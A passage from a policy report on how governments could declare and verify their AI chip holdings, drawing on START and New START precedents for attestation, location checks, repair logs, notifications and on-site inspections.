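4. The checker uses the public key to test the signature, and the certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

The random number is new each time, so a recording of an old answer can't be reused. Nvidia publishes certificates for its devices through a public web service. Intel offers a service that checks the answers of Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200, one chip at a time or several together (Intel, 2026).

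Under START, however, each country numbered its own missiles, whereas a chip gets its key from its maker. China would therefore have to trust an American company's certificates when it checked the American stock. A company under pressure from its government could issue genuine-looking certificates for chips that do not exist, or issue the same identity twice. Washington would have the same worry about Chinese-made chips. China's main cybersecurity regulator has already summoned Nvidia over its chips' verification functions, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*.

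Declaring makers' serial numbers would also reveal more to a rival than a government might like. If China listed the serial numbers of its Nvidia chips, the United States could compare them with the company's sales records and trace the smugglers' route. China would then have a strong reason to leave the smuggled chips off its declaration. START's rule suggests that each government could instead issue its own numbers and attach them to the chips itself. Inspectors would then lose the maker's certificate as a check, at least for chips that the government did not want traced back to a seller.

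### What an owner could falsify

The crudest way to cheat is to present fake servers. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes companies that pass export audits by showing inspectors non-functional replicas while the real chips are elsewhere. Checking labels and counting units would not expose the replicas, but attestation would, because a replica has no key to sign with.

A more capable owner could extract the key from its own chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this the main security problem for remote checks. Once the owner has the key, it can move the chip to a secret site and have another computer answer the checks in its place. A government declaring its own chips is a harder case than a small-scale smuggler, because the government keeps the chips for years and can employ well-equipped laboratories.

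In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by features of the hardware instead of by a stored key. Their method recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Identifying chips in a register of 100,000 would be much harder, because many more of them would resemble one another. The two sides would also need to fingerprint each chip at the start, while they were sure it was the right one.

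Another approach is to make the hardware resist tampering. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would work beside an AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects interference. They think developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but they say the vast majority of the verification methods they review need years of research first. The MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, faces the same delay, so it would start by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips while tamper-resistant devices are developed.

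Simple seals are available now, and New START provides a precedent. The United States kept some bombers at a base in Arizona, sealed against dust and heat. Russian inspectors could read each bomber's number and put their own tamper-proof seals on its weapons bays. On later visits they only had to check that the seals were intact. Inspectors could seal racks of chips the same way, though technicians have to open racks for repairs far more often than anyone opens a stored bomber.

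### Checking where a chip is

Attestation can also give a rough location. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who works on chip security, explains the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip returns a signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

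maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server's message within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot speed it up. If the owner has extracted the chip's key, though, it can put a computer near the server to answer for a chip in another country.

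The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated in 2024 that a software version of location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* also recommends combining the checks with a central chip registry, which would resemble a compute declaration. CNAS (2025), another think tank, proposed software that would let an owner prove that a chip was not in China. Researchers have demonstrated the technique on H100s, according to Transformer.

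Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, judges that officials or companies could start using delay checks within about a year. She notes that the checks reveal little about chips that are in transit or in a warehouse and not yet switched on. She would therefore use them for routine monitoring and send inspectors, or ask for a live video tour, when something looked wrong, though owners could stage the video, perhaps with AI-generated footage. She adds that export controls would be a useful trial for methods that a future international agreement on AI might need.

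Location verification has two more limits that matter for a declaration between governments. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but START listed coordinates to within about a mile, and the area within 20 miles of a city center may include dozens of data centers. Armed forces also often keep classified clusters off the internet, so those clusters could not answer a landmark server. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for chip tracking, suggests on-site audits for such data centers.

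### Chip tracking in American law

The United States has come close to requiring location checks on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*), and a House committee approved a version in March 2026. That version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could tell whether someone had diverted them. The mechanism could be hardware, software or periodic audits. Rehman objects that owners could move chips before an audit they knew was coming.

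Accounts conflict on whether chips can be tracked. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista* (2026) adds that CSET found signals from the chip to be the cheapest of the bill's options, and that the bill would let officials locate a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to have a valid licence to run.

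By November the Senate had put the act into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the final text. Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has every year for half a century.

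Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software lists a customer's chips and, according to the company, uses attestation to confirm their integrity. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that Nvidia said on 30 November it would require "neoclouds" (firms that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia also plans physical checks. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the cryptographic check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, and that the company has given neither a start date nor a method for establishing location.

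These measures would be of limited help to a compute declaration because they apply to chips outside the United States and send the information to Nvidia and American officials. Beijing would learn nothing from them about a cluster at an American weapons laboratory. Their main value for a declaration is practical experience with reading very large numbers of chip identities and dealing with the errors.

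### Racks as canisters

New START allowed each side 800 launchers and bombers. The planned Solstice, a single government machine, would have 100,000 chips. Storing that many serial numbers is easy, but no inspector could read them all in person, and the owner would have to keep the list accurate through constant repairs. If technicians replaced 5 percent of the chips in a year, the list for that one machine would change 5,000 times, or about 14 times a day.

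It may be better to number racks than individual chips. Nvidia sells its newer chips in racks of 72, so 100,000 chips would fill about 1,390 racks. Older servers hold eight chips each and often sit four to a rack, so the same number of chips would fill 3,125. Both counts are closer to the scale of the nuclear treaties. A full rack of the newer kind is also hard to move unnoticed because it weighs more than a tonne, while one person can carry a chip out of a building.

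A number on a rack does not prove that the rack contains any chips, which is why START's pairing is worth copying. The rack would take the place of the canister, with a number that inspectors can read from the aisle. The owner would submit a list that links each rack to its circuit boards, and each board to its chips. Inspectors could use attestation to check the contents of a sample of racks. Nvidia presented work at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) on attesting dozens of processors and switches in one rack as a single system, and described it as a challenge. A version of START's exemption for older missiles would also help. Racks of A100s, which lack the newer chips' stronger identity checks, could have only an outer number and a list of serial numbers.

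The analogy is weakest on repairs. New START treated a canister as holding the same missile from the time it left the factory until the owner launched the missile or removed it for destruction. Technicians replace failed chips, so the pairing of chip and housing would change often.

### A repaired board

Country A's intelligence agency, from the earlier example, has 4,000 H100s. Suppose they sit in 125 racks, each with four boards of eight chips, and that the agency has since declared nine spares in a storeroom. Eight of the spares are on board 501, and the ninth, chip 4009, is loose. In the list, rack 57 holds boards 225 to 228, and board 227 holds chips 1809 to 1816.

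In March, chip 1812 fails. An inspector who visits on 10 March finds board 501 in rack 57, with chips 4001 to 4008. The rack has the right number of chips, so a simple count would show nothing wrong. But eight chips from the list are missing, and eight that should be in the storeroom are running. It could be a repair, or the agency could have sent board 227 to a secret site. The agency's repair log would settle most of the question:

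| Date | What happened | Chips affected | Where the old part went |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Technicians replaced board 227 in rack 57 with spare board 501 | 1809–1816 out, 4001–4008 in | Board 227 to a contractor's repair plant |
| 20 March | The contractor replaced chip 1812 on board 227 with chip 4009 | 1812 out, 4009 in | Chip 1812 to a sealed scrap bin |
| 28 March | The contractor returned board 227 | None | Board 227 to the storeroom as a spare |

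On 10 March the inspector would see only the first line, which gives the location of board 227. Each entry needs the numbers of the old and new parts, the date and the old part's destination. The declared total stays at 4,009 until the agency reports chip 1812 as scrap, and then falls to 4,008.

The agency could also write the entry after the inspector asked about it. To prevent this, it could send the other government a daily hash of the log, a short code computed from the log's contents. The code would reveal nothing about the repairs, but if the agency later altered an old entry, the log would no longer produce the same code.

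The failure of chip 1812 is harder to verify, because the agency might send a working chip to a secret site and report it as broken. If the agency kept broken chips in a sealed bin until the next visit, inspectors could read the serial number, much as START inspectors read the number on a missile's first stage when it came out of its canister. A dead chip cannot sign a challenge to prove its identity, though, and the agency could print the number on any broken H100. This uncertainty hardly matters for one chip, but if the agency reported several hundred failures in a few months, the other side would have good reason to ask for the broken chips and test them.

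## Reporting arrivals, moves and removals

Country A's repair log is a domestic record, and the other government would learn of it only through an inspector's questions. START and New START required each side to report its own changes in a fixed form by a fixed deadline. A government that declared its chips could report changes the same way, but it would have far more of them.

### The schedule

Under both treaties, each side sent a complete new set of data within 30 days of the end of every six-month period. Between these exchanges, it reported most changes within five days. New START's periods began on 1 March and 1 September. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a notice sent under the five-day rule had to contain enough information for the other side to correct its own copy of the database: the number and type of items, the location and its coordinates,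 the date and the unique identifiers.

If a crew lifted a missile out of its silo for maintenance, both the missile and the silo became "non-deployed". The owner had five days to report the change, even if the missile never left its base.

New START made an exception for warheads, which each side reported only in the six-monthly update. The update gave a national total, separate totals for land-based and submarine missiles, and a figure for each base. START needed no exception because its warhead total followed from the missile count. New START counted the warheads actually loaded, so a five-day rule would have required a message whenever technicians added or removed one.

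The other notices still helped each side estimate warheads between updates. When a missile goes into storage, or a submarine unloads its missiles for long maintenance, the warheads on them also stop counting toward the deployed total, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025).

### Formats, channels and totals

START had 153 numbered message formats, which the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* lists by title. Format 26, for example, reported that a missile had completed a transit, and Format 142 asked the other side to clarify an earlier message. New START had about 40 formats and reused START's layouts where possible. Every message began with the sender, the year, a running number for that year and the format number, so the recipient could spot a missing message from a gap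 in the running numbers. Fixed formats would be even more useful for chips, since software could read the messages and update the database.

Washington and Moscow sent these messages through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which they set up under a 1987 agreement to pass on such notices. The United States and China have no equivalent for AI, though the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 could perhaps become one.

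The United States and Russia exchanged New START notifications at a steady rate. The total was over 2,300 by May 2012, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), and 19,852 by 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. The official count on 1 February 2023 was 25,449, an average of about 2,100 a year, or six a day, from both sides together. Inspections stopped in March 2020, but the notifications continued at close to 2,000 a year. They were probably less useful without inspections, since the U.S. State Department (2023) describes most of them as a way to check compliance "especially in combination with on-site inspections."

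START also let a side disperse its forces from their bases in a crisis and, while they were away, suspend its notices and refuse inspections. It had to announce the suspension, and afterwards send a full update of its data and many of the notices it had missed. Armed forces would probably want a similar clause for chips, for instance when they ship a cluster to a field headquarters.

Most START notices stayed confidential until three months after the activity they described, and each side could ask for a longer period in some cases. The two governments never published unique identifiers or reports of accidental losses and irreparable damage. A compute agreement might need the same protection for reports of failed chips, because a chipmaker would not want competitors to see its failure rates.

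### One missile's move

A five-day deadline only works if the government hears about the change from its own people in time. The U.S. Air Force's START reporting instruction, whose sample entries date from 1993 and 1994, shows how much work this took. Suppose a base sends a Minuteman missile to another site:

1. When the missile leaves, a unit files message 953, "Departure of a Missile". This message is purely internal and gives the expected time of arrival. Staff enter it in a log, which warns them that a treaty notice will soon be due.
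2. When the missile arrives, a unit prepares Format 26, the treaty's report of a completed transit, on a dedicated computer system. It telephones its major command, the next level up, to say that the message is coming.
3. The major command reviews the message.
4. The Air Force's Central Node approves it and removes the missile's serial number, which the Air Force used for its own tracking but START did not require.
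5. The message goes to the American risk reduction center, which sends it to Moscow.

If the computers failed, units could fax the notice, and the Central Node then added the coordinates. The unit, the major command and the Central Node each had their own checklist.

START required notice of a bomber's visit to another facility only if the visit lasted over 24 hours, but the Air Force also recorded departures and arrivals in internal messages. One sample entry lists a bomber due at 21:40 Greenwich time that landed at 21:59. Without such records, headquarters would not have known when a visit passed 24 hours.

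New START also limited each transit between facilities to 30 days. Without a limit, an owner could have kept missiles in transit indefinitely, and inspectors would not have known where to find them.

A government declaring chips would need a similar but longer reporting chain. An Air Force base reports to the Air Force, but a government's chips may be held by a weapons laboratory, an intelligence agency, a repair contractor and a cloud company. Each would need staff who knew what to report, and a central office would have to check the messages for secrets. The Air Force's practice of removing serial numbers is useful here, because it let units keep detailed records without sending all of them abroad.

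### How items left the list

Under New START, owners removing a missile from the database had to send three notices for each elimination: one at least 30 days before starting, one within five days of starting, and one within five days of finishing. They also sent an annual plan in January.

Owners had to eliminate solid-fuel missiles by one of the agreed methods. They could blow up the first stage, after which nothing more was required. They could burn out the fuel, then either cut the casing in two or cut a hole in it at least a metre wide. Or they could wash out the fuel, then crush, flatten or halve the casing. Each side could choose its own method for liquid-fuel missiles, as long as it made the missile unusable.

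After burning or washing out the fuel, the owner left the casing or its pieces in the open for 60 days, where satellites could see them. The other side could inspect them during the first 30 days. If the owner instead collected several casings and presented them together, it had to leave them out for only 30 days, and inspectors could visit during that period.

To eliminate a bomber, its owner cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two, away from any joint where a factory could have rejoined the parts. Satellites alone could confirm the result, so New START required no inspection.

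Missiles could also leave the list when the owner launched them or fired their engines on the ground. The U.S. State Department reports that the United States removed 14 missiles in 2024 by launching three in tests, firing six on the ground and destroying five by the agreed procedures. Under New START, owners could also remove items that were lost in accidents or so badly damaged that repair was impractical or too expensive. That exception would be too broad for chips, because an owner could claim that almost any faulty chip was too expensive to repair.

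### Reporting changes to chips

Most of these rules have a plausible counterpart for chips:

| Change | Rule for missiles | Possible rule for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Notice before a solid-fuel missile left the factory | Notice before a rack leaves the assembly plant |
| Transfer | Notice within five days, at most 30 days in transit | The same, rack by rack |
| Upgrade | START notice of an increase in a missile's throw-weight | Notice when new software raises a chip's speed |
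| Failure | Notice of irreparable damage | Regular list of failed chips, with serial numbers |
| Scrapping | Three notices, an agreed method and time for inspection | The same for each bin of failed chips |

Satellites cannot see a dead chip, so leaving it in the open for 60 days would be pointless. The 30-day inspection period would work better. The sealed scrap bin from the earlier example could stay shut until inspectors came or the period ended. New START's rule for collected casings is a precedent for checking chips in batches.

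The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter than New START. Governments would have to give at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, at home or abroad. An international technical body would have to approve each transfer, and its inspectors could watch. A government could move chips first only in an emergency, for safety or security reasons, and would have to report the move as soon as practicable.

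Under New START neither side needed the other's permission to move a missile. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, so on a plain reading either could block the other's transfers. Such a veto fits an agreement meant to stop the development of superintelligence, but it would be hard to persuade a defence ministry that had agreed only to declare its chips to accept one. A declaration agreement could require notice of transfers without requiring approval.

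The draft also counts broken, surplus and retired chips as working until the technical body has arranged to certify their destruction. Owners could not destroy them without oversight, and could not salvage or resell the parts without permission. In the earlier example, an agency reports a working chip as broken and sends it to a secret site. Under this rule, the agency would gain nothing from the false report, because the chip would stay on its total and the agency would eventually have to present it for inspection.

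This would cause owners some inconvenience, because they normally return faulty chips to the maker under warranty and would now need permission to do so. The declared total would also be too high whenever inspectors fell behind. That overcount would be a minor fault if the government had to declare its chips but faced no limit on their number, and it would give the owner a reason to have chips destroyed promptly.

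### How many messages a large site would send

An estimate needs a failure rate, and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) provides the data for one. While Meta trained its models on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from GPU memory in 54 days:

yearly failure rate = (220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9 percent

This is probably too high, because some chips will have worked again after a restart and one bad chip can cause several interruptions. At 9 percent, a site with 100,000 chips would have 9,000 failures a year, or about 25 a day, compared with the 5,000 a year assumed earlier for Solstice.

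Rules like New START's would require seven messages for a failure like that of chip 1812 in Country A. The agency would send one when the spare board went into the rack, one when the damaged board went to the repair plant, one when the contractor replaced the chip, one when the board came back, and three about destroying the dead chip. At 9,000 failures a year, the agency would send 63,000 messages for a single site, about 30 times as many as the United States and Russia together sent in a typical year of New START.

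Batching would reduce this sharply:

| Rule | Messages a year | Failures in each |
|---|---|---|
| A message for every step | 63,000 | 1 |
| A message for every failed chip | 9,000 | 1 |
| A list every five days | 73 | about 123 |
| A list every month | 12 | 750 |
| Only the six-monthly update | 2 | 4,500 |

New START allowed several items in one elimination notice, so batching has a precedent. The burden comes from having officials approve each message, as the Air Force did. The data itself is easy to handle, since 63,000 lines fit in a modest spreadsheet.

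Deliveries would add little reporting. If the site reported them by the rack, it would send about 1,390 messages in total, all while it was filling up. Transfers could be more troublesome because the MIRI draft's 14-day rule seems to cover boards sent out for repair. At 25 failures a day, about 350 boards would be waiting to leave at any time. With eight chips on each board, that is 2,800 chips, nearly 3 percent of the site, and the owner would need spares for all of them. One remedy, modeled on New START's annual elimination plan, would be to approve a repair plant and a route once a year and then let boards travel without separate notice.

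If a batched list gives only totals, a site that removes 750 chips and installs 750 spares reports no change, so the other side cannot tell a month of repairs from a month in which 750 working chips went somewhere else. If the list gives serial numbers and dates, the other side can follow each chip, but only after the fact. An owner could still lend out a block of chips between lists, take them back before the next one was due and leave the loan out. New START's five-day deadline left a similar gap, but an owner gains little from having a missile away from its base for four days, whereas chips do useful work every hour.

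The delay with a monthly list is long enough to matter. Suppose the 750 chips on one list were H100s, all working and connected at a secret site. Running at half their top speed with eight-bit numbers, they would reach 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's limit for a training run, in about 16 days. A five-day list with serial numbers, backed by the daily hash of the repair log, would be a sensible compromise, though the hash would not prevent someone from making a false entry in the first place.

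### Rented chips that change users

All these notices begin with a physical event, such as a delivery, a move or a repair, but a government can add to its computing power without one. Suppose a company in Country B runs 20,000 H100s, and Country A's defence ministry rents 5,000 of them. The ministry then takes over the other 15,000. An employee changes the list of authorised users, and no chips move. The building may draw the same power as before, because the previous customers were keeping those chips busy. An inspector who counted the chips before and after the change would get 20,000 both times.

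New START's closest parallel to a chip passing from civilian to military use was the conversion of a nuclear bomber to carry only conventional weapons. The aircraft could stay in the same air force, but its owner had to alter it so that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons, show the other side the first converted bomber of each type, and keep each one on the ground for 30 days for inspection. This worked because the conversion left physical evidence on the aircraft, whereas a chip looks the same whether a bank or an army is using it.

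The parties could instead tie notices to contracts. A government would report within five days whenever it signed, enlarged or ended a contract for more than, say, 1,000 H100-equivalents. It would report chips it had the right to use, even if it had not started using them, so that a ministry with an option on 15,000 chips could not leave them undeclared until a crisis. Average on-demand use could wait for the six-monthly update, as warhead counts did under New START.

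Such notices would be difficult to check because the evidence is in the records of a company that may be in a third country and has other customers to protect. A ministry could also rent through a contractor that the other side would not recognize. Many governments can requisition private property in an emergency, which leaves no contract to report. Since companies hold most of the known computing power, the chips a government could gain use of in these ways may well outnumber those it declares.

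## Checking the declared data on site

If a government declares 4,000 chips at one of its own sites, inspectors can go there and check the number. Contracts for rented chips give them much less to look at, so inspections would mostly cover chips that a government holds itself or has contractors run. START and New START had long and detailed inspection rules. Most of these rules dealt with how to let foreign officials check a number without showing them much else, a problem that a compute agreement would share.

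### From twelve kinds of visit to two

START had 12 types of on-site inspection, and New START combined most of them into two. The table draws on a 2011 Congressional Research Service comparison of the two systems.

| What inspectors checked | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| The first set of data | One visit to every declared site, 45 to 165 days after entry into force | No visits, because START's last data served as the starting point |
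| Updated data | 15 visits a year | Type One at bases, Type Two elsewhere |
| Warheads on a missile | 10 visits a year | Part of a Type One visit |
| Sites that had left the list | 3 visits a year | Type Two |
| Mobile missiles back from an exercise | After each exercise | No visits |
| Destroyed or converted weapons | As needed | Type Two |

START thus allowed 28 short-notice visits a year, and New START allowed 18. US officials argued that this was hardly a cut because each Type One visit combined two jobs that START had counted separately. Ten Type One visits were therefore equivalent to 20 START visits, and the eight Type Two visits brought the total to 28. The number of Russian sites open to inspection had also fallen, from 60 to about 34, so American inspectors could visit each site about once every two years on average under either treaty. The comparison slightly favors New START,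 because the eight Type Two visits also had to cover destroyed weapons, which START's inspectors could check without using any of their 28 visits.

The United States and Russia each used all 18 of their inspections in New START's first year, according to the U.S. State Department. The Federation of American Scientists reported that they had carried out 328 between them by 2020. Nine years of full quotas would total 324, so both countries must have used nearly every inspection available to them until inspections stopped in March 2020. Russia blocked inspections from resuming in August 2022, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

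New START could skip the first round of visits only because START's inspectors had already carried one out. The first compute agreement would need its own first round. If a country declared 34 sites and inspectors visited them one at a time within START's 120-day window, they would have to start a new one about every three and a half days.

### One visit to a missile base

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* sets out each stage of a Type One visit. Suppose American inspectors wanted to check a Russian base for missiles in silos:

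1. **Notice.** The United States told Russia, at least 32 hours ahead, when a team would land at one of two agreed airports. It did not yet name the base.
2. **Arrival.** Up to ten inspectors landed. They came from a list of no more than 300 names, and Russia could reject a name only on narrow grounds, such as a criminal conviction. Russian escorts examined the team's equipment.
3. **Choice of base.** Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base in writing. Russia then had an hour to freeze it. No missile could leave, nor any container large enough to hold one, and nobody could open a silo or start work on warheads.
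4. **Journey.** Russia had to bring the team to the base within 24 hours of the leader's choice.
5. **Briefing.** Within an hour of the team's arrival, the escorts gave the leader written figures for the base as it stood at the freeze, including the number of warheads on each missile.
6. **Choice of missile.** Only then did the leader pick one missile to open, and one silo that Russia had declared empty.
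7. **Opening.** The inspectors confirmed with a satellite receiver that they were at the right silo. They watched its rim, normally from within 50 metres, while Russian crews removed the front of the missile, and they checked that the crews' vehicles held no other warheads.
8. **Covers.** The crews put covers over the warheads. They could do this out of the inspectors' sight, in a room that the inspectors had searched and whose exits they watched or sealed.
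9. **Count.** Each inspector had up to 15 minutes to count the covered warheads from a distance of no more than five metres.
10. **The rest of the base.** The inspectors looked into the empty silo and went through the maintenance building, where they read the numbers on stored missiles. They had 24 hours for this part.
11. **Report.** The two sides completed a written report. If the escorts could not explain an object or building, they photographed it at the inspectors' request and attached the picture.

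The inspection was effective largely because of the order of these steps. Russia had to state the number of warheads on every missile at the base before it knew which missile the team would open, so inspectors could catch a false figure for any of them. Russia had known for more than a day that a team was coming, but it learned which base only after the team had landed. The team could then take up to another day to reach the base, but the freeze barred Russia from moving missiles or starting work on warheads after the first hour. If the "empty" silo turned out to hold a missile, the inspectors could count its warheads too.

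Once the leader had named a base, Russia also had to say how many of the base's missiles were there. If fewer than half were present, the leader could pick another base or fly home without using up one of the year's visits. The minimum was 30 percent for submarine missiles, many of which are at sea, and 70 percent for bombers.

### What the inspectors could not see

Covers were the main way to protect secrets during inspections. START allowed one cover to hide the whole front of a missile, as long as inspectors could still tell that the missile carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to its type. New START required inspectors to confirm the exact number, so each warhead needed its own cover or its own cone on a shared cover. Inspectors could look at the covers beforehand and measure the hard ones to check that none was big enough to hide two warheads.

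Some missiles also carry decoys or ballast, which look much like warheads once covered. The host had to satisfy the inspectors that such an object was not nuclear, and could use a neutron counter to do so. The team first took a background reading at least 50 metres from the missile and calculated a threshold from it. If the reading beside the object was no higher than the threshold, the report listed the object as non-nuclear, and the inspectors learned nothing about its design.

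Inspectors could speak to the base's staff only through the escorts. Only the host country could take photographs, which it did when the inspectors asked.

New START allowed inspections at repair plants for missiles and mobile launchers, but not at the shipyards that overhaul submarines. A submarine under repair stayed on the list of its home base. This kept foreign officers away from some of a navy's most sensitive workplaces. In return, neither side could look into the launch tubes of a submarine in a yard, and each had to rely on satellites and the owner's notices. The loss was bearable, since crews unload the missiles before a long repair and a submarine is too large to lose track of. The host also could not escape a visit by moving a submarine into dry dock, because the freeze barred such moves.

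The same concession would weaken verification much more with chips. A repair contractor probably has civilian customers and would prefer not to receive inspectors, so a government might propose listing boards under repair at their home site. But only the faulty chips on those boards have stopped working, and satellites can't see any of them. By the earlier estimate, a site with 100,000 chips could have nearly 3,000 waiting to go out for repair at any time. If inspectors could never visit the repair plant, the owner could keep that many chips working elsewhere and report them as broken.

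New START let a government temporarily exempt a site from inspection, for instance when an air base was supporting a military operation or had been damaged by a storm. The government had to explain the reason through diplomatic channels, and the two sides expected exemptions to be rare. A military data center may support operations every day of the year, so its owner would always have a reason to exempt it. A compute agreement would need a limit on exemptions, such as 30 days a year for each site.

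### Would governments let inspectors into a data center?

Baker argues that states would, after some preparation, accept on-site inspections of their AI chips. States have already let international inspectors and video cameras near centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, even though the designs are sensitive. The United States and Russia have let each other's officers stand a few metres from their warheads. If researchers can develop ways to check chips without exposing the data and software on them, the main remaining worry is that inspectors would be physically close to something secret, a risk states have already accepted with nuclear secrets.

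Covers are the part of the inspection model that transfers least well to data centers. A warhead's secrets are in its shape and materials, and a cover hides the shape. A data center's secrets move through its cables and memory while inspectors are on site. They may include intercepted messages, target lists and the weights of a model (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work). Weights fit on a pocket-sized storage device, and a stolen copy works as well as the original, whereas nobody can build a warhead from a glimpse of one. An inspector left alone for a minute could also damage the cooling or plug in a device that sends data out for months.

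States have not always accepted inspectors. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the number of on-site inspections, according to the Congressional Research Service. Inspectors did not enter missile bases until more than 20 years later, after a very different Soviet leadership had come to power.

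*Trust but Quantify*, a 2026 study by Wan, Miars and colleagues at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START came first with 58.69 and New START second with 56.84. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, so the decimals mean little, but the ranking is plausible. The researchers attribute the high scores to "political symmetry", meaning that both sides had the same reasons and the same ability to demand strict checks. They expect deep access to AI systems and training data to be much harder to justify.

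This counts against Baker's optimism, because the symmetry is missing for chips. The United States has more of them and controls the supply of the best ones. But Wan and colleagues are writing mainly about access to models and data. The risk of exposing live secrets is greatest when an inspector connects something to a machine. It is much smaller when an escorted inspector reads numbers from an aisle, which can be enough to check the declared list.

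### A visit to a military data center

Country A's intelligence agency has 4,000 H100s in 125 racks, with some spares in a storeroom. A visit could follow the same steps as a New START inspection, with two changes.

New START's freeze mostly stopped items from leaving a site, because the fear was that the host would hide extra missiles. A chip owner might instead list chips at one site while using them at another, then try to return them before inspectors arrived, so a freeze for chips must also stop deliveries. The notice should also be shorter, because an owner with 32 hours' warning could truck chips back to every site they were missing from. Inspectors living in the host's capital could give a few hours' notice instead.

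At the briefing, the agency would hand over its current list of racks, boards and chips, the repair log up to that hour, and a floor plan showing the power supply to each room. The team leader would then choose which chips to check.

| Area | What inspectors see | What the agency hides |
|---|---|---|
| Server hall | All 125 racks and their numbers | Cables, switches and screens, behind covers or switched off |
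| Chosen chips | A signed answer from each chip | All software and data, which technicians clear first |
| Storeroom and scrap bin | Every spare and dead chip, with its serial number | Names of suppliers |
| Power room | Total capacity | Past readings, which would show when the agency was busy |
| Analysts' offices | A look from the doorway, if the room has enough power for servers | Everything else |

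To check a chip, an agency technician must first disconnect its board from the network while the inspector watches, because otherwise a chip in another city could supply the answer. The inspector then writes a new random number on paper, and the technician types it in. The chip signs the number, as in the attestation procedure, and the technician prints the answer. The inspector takes the printout outside the building and tests the signature on a laptop, using the maker's certificates. Nothing that belongs to the inspectors touches the agency's machines, which follows New START's rule on cameras. An owner that had extracted the chip's key could still cheat.

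The list of items hidden from inspectors should include cables, because their layout shows how many chips can work together on one job, which may be more sensitive than the number of chips. A rival would want this information for the same reason, so negotiators would probably argue about whether cables can be hidden.

The excluded rooms are harder to check. New START's inspectors could enter only those structures and open only those containers that were large enough to hold a declared item. Chips are too small for a size test, so electrical capacity could again be used instead. Inspectors could look into any room whose supply exceeded 20 kilowatts, and the agency could keep them out of the rest. A closed office might hold boxes of unused chips, but they would not be running. Each inspector could have three minutes at the door, the time that New START gave an inspector to look down into a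 silo and confirm that a missile's front section was gone.

Baker adds several measures against moving chips during a visit. Inspectors would watch the exits and check anything taken out of a room they have not yet inspected. Cameras would cover the areas where the owner says there are no chips. Sites would also have to keep each chip for a minimum period, so that an owner could not repeatedly explain a missing chip by saying it had left the day before. An intelligence agency might accept guards on the doors but would probably refuse permanent cameras.

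### How many chips to check

No team could test 100,000 chips in a day, but it would not need to. If a share *f* of the entries on a list is false and inspectors check *n* entries at random, the probability that they find at least one false entry is

probability = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of the entries are false, each check has a 99 percent chance of missing a false one. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the inspectors find at least one false entry about 95 percent of the time. The next table gives the number of checks needed for 95 percent confidence.

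| Share of false entries | False entries among 100,000 chips | Checks needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 |

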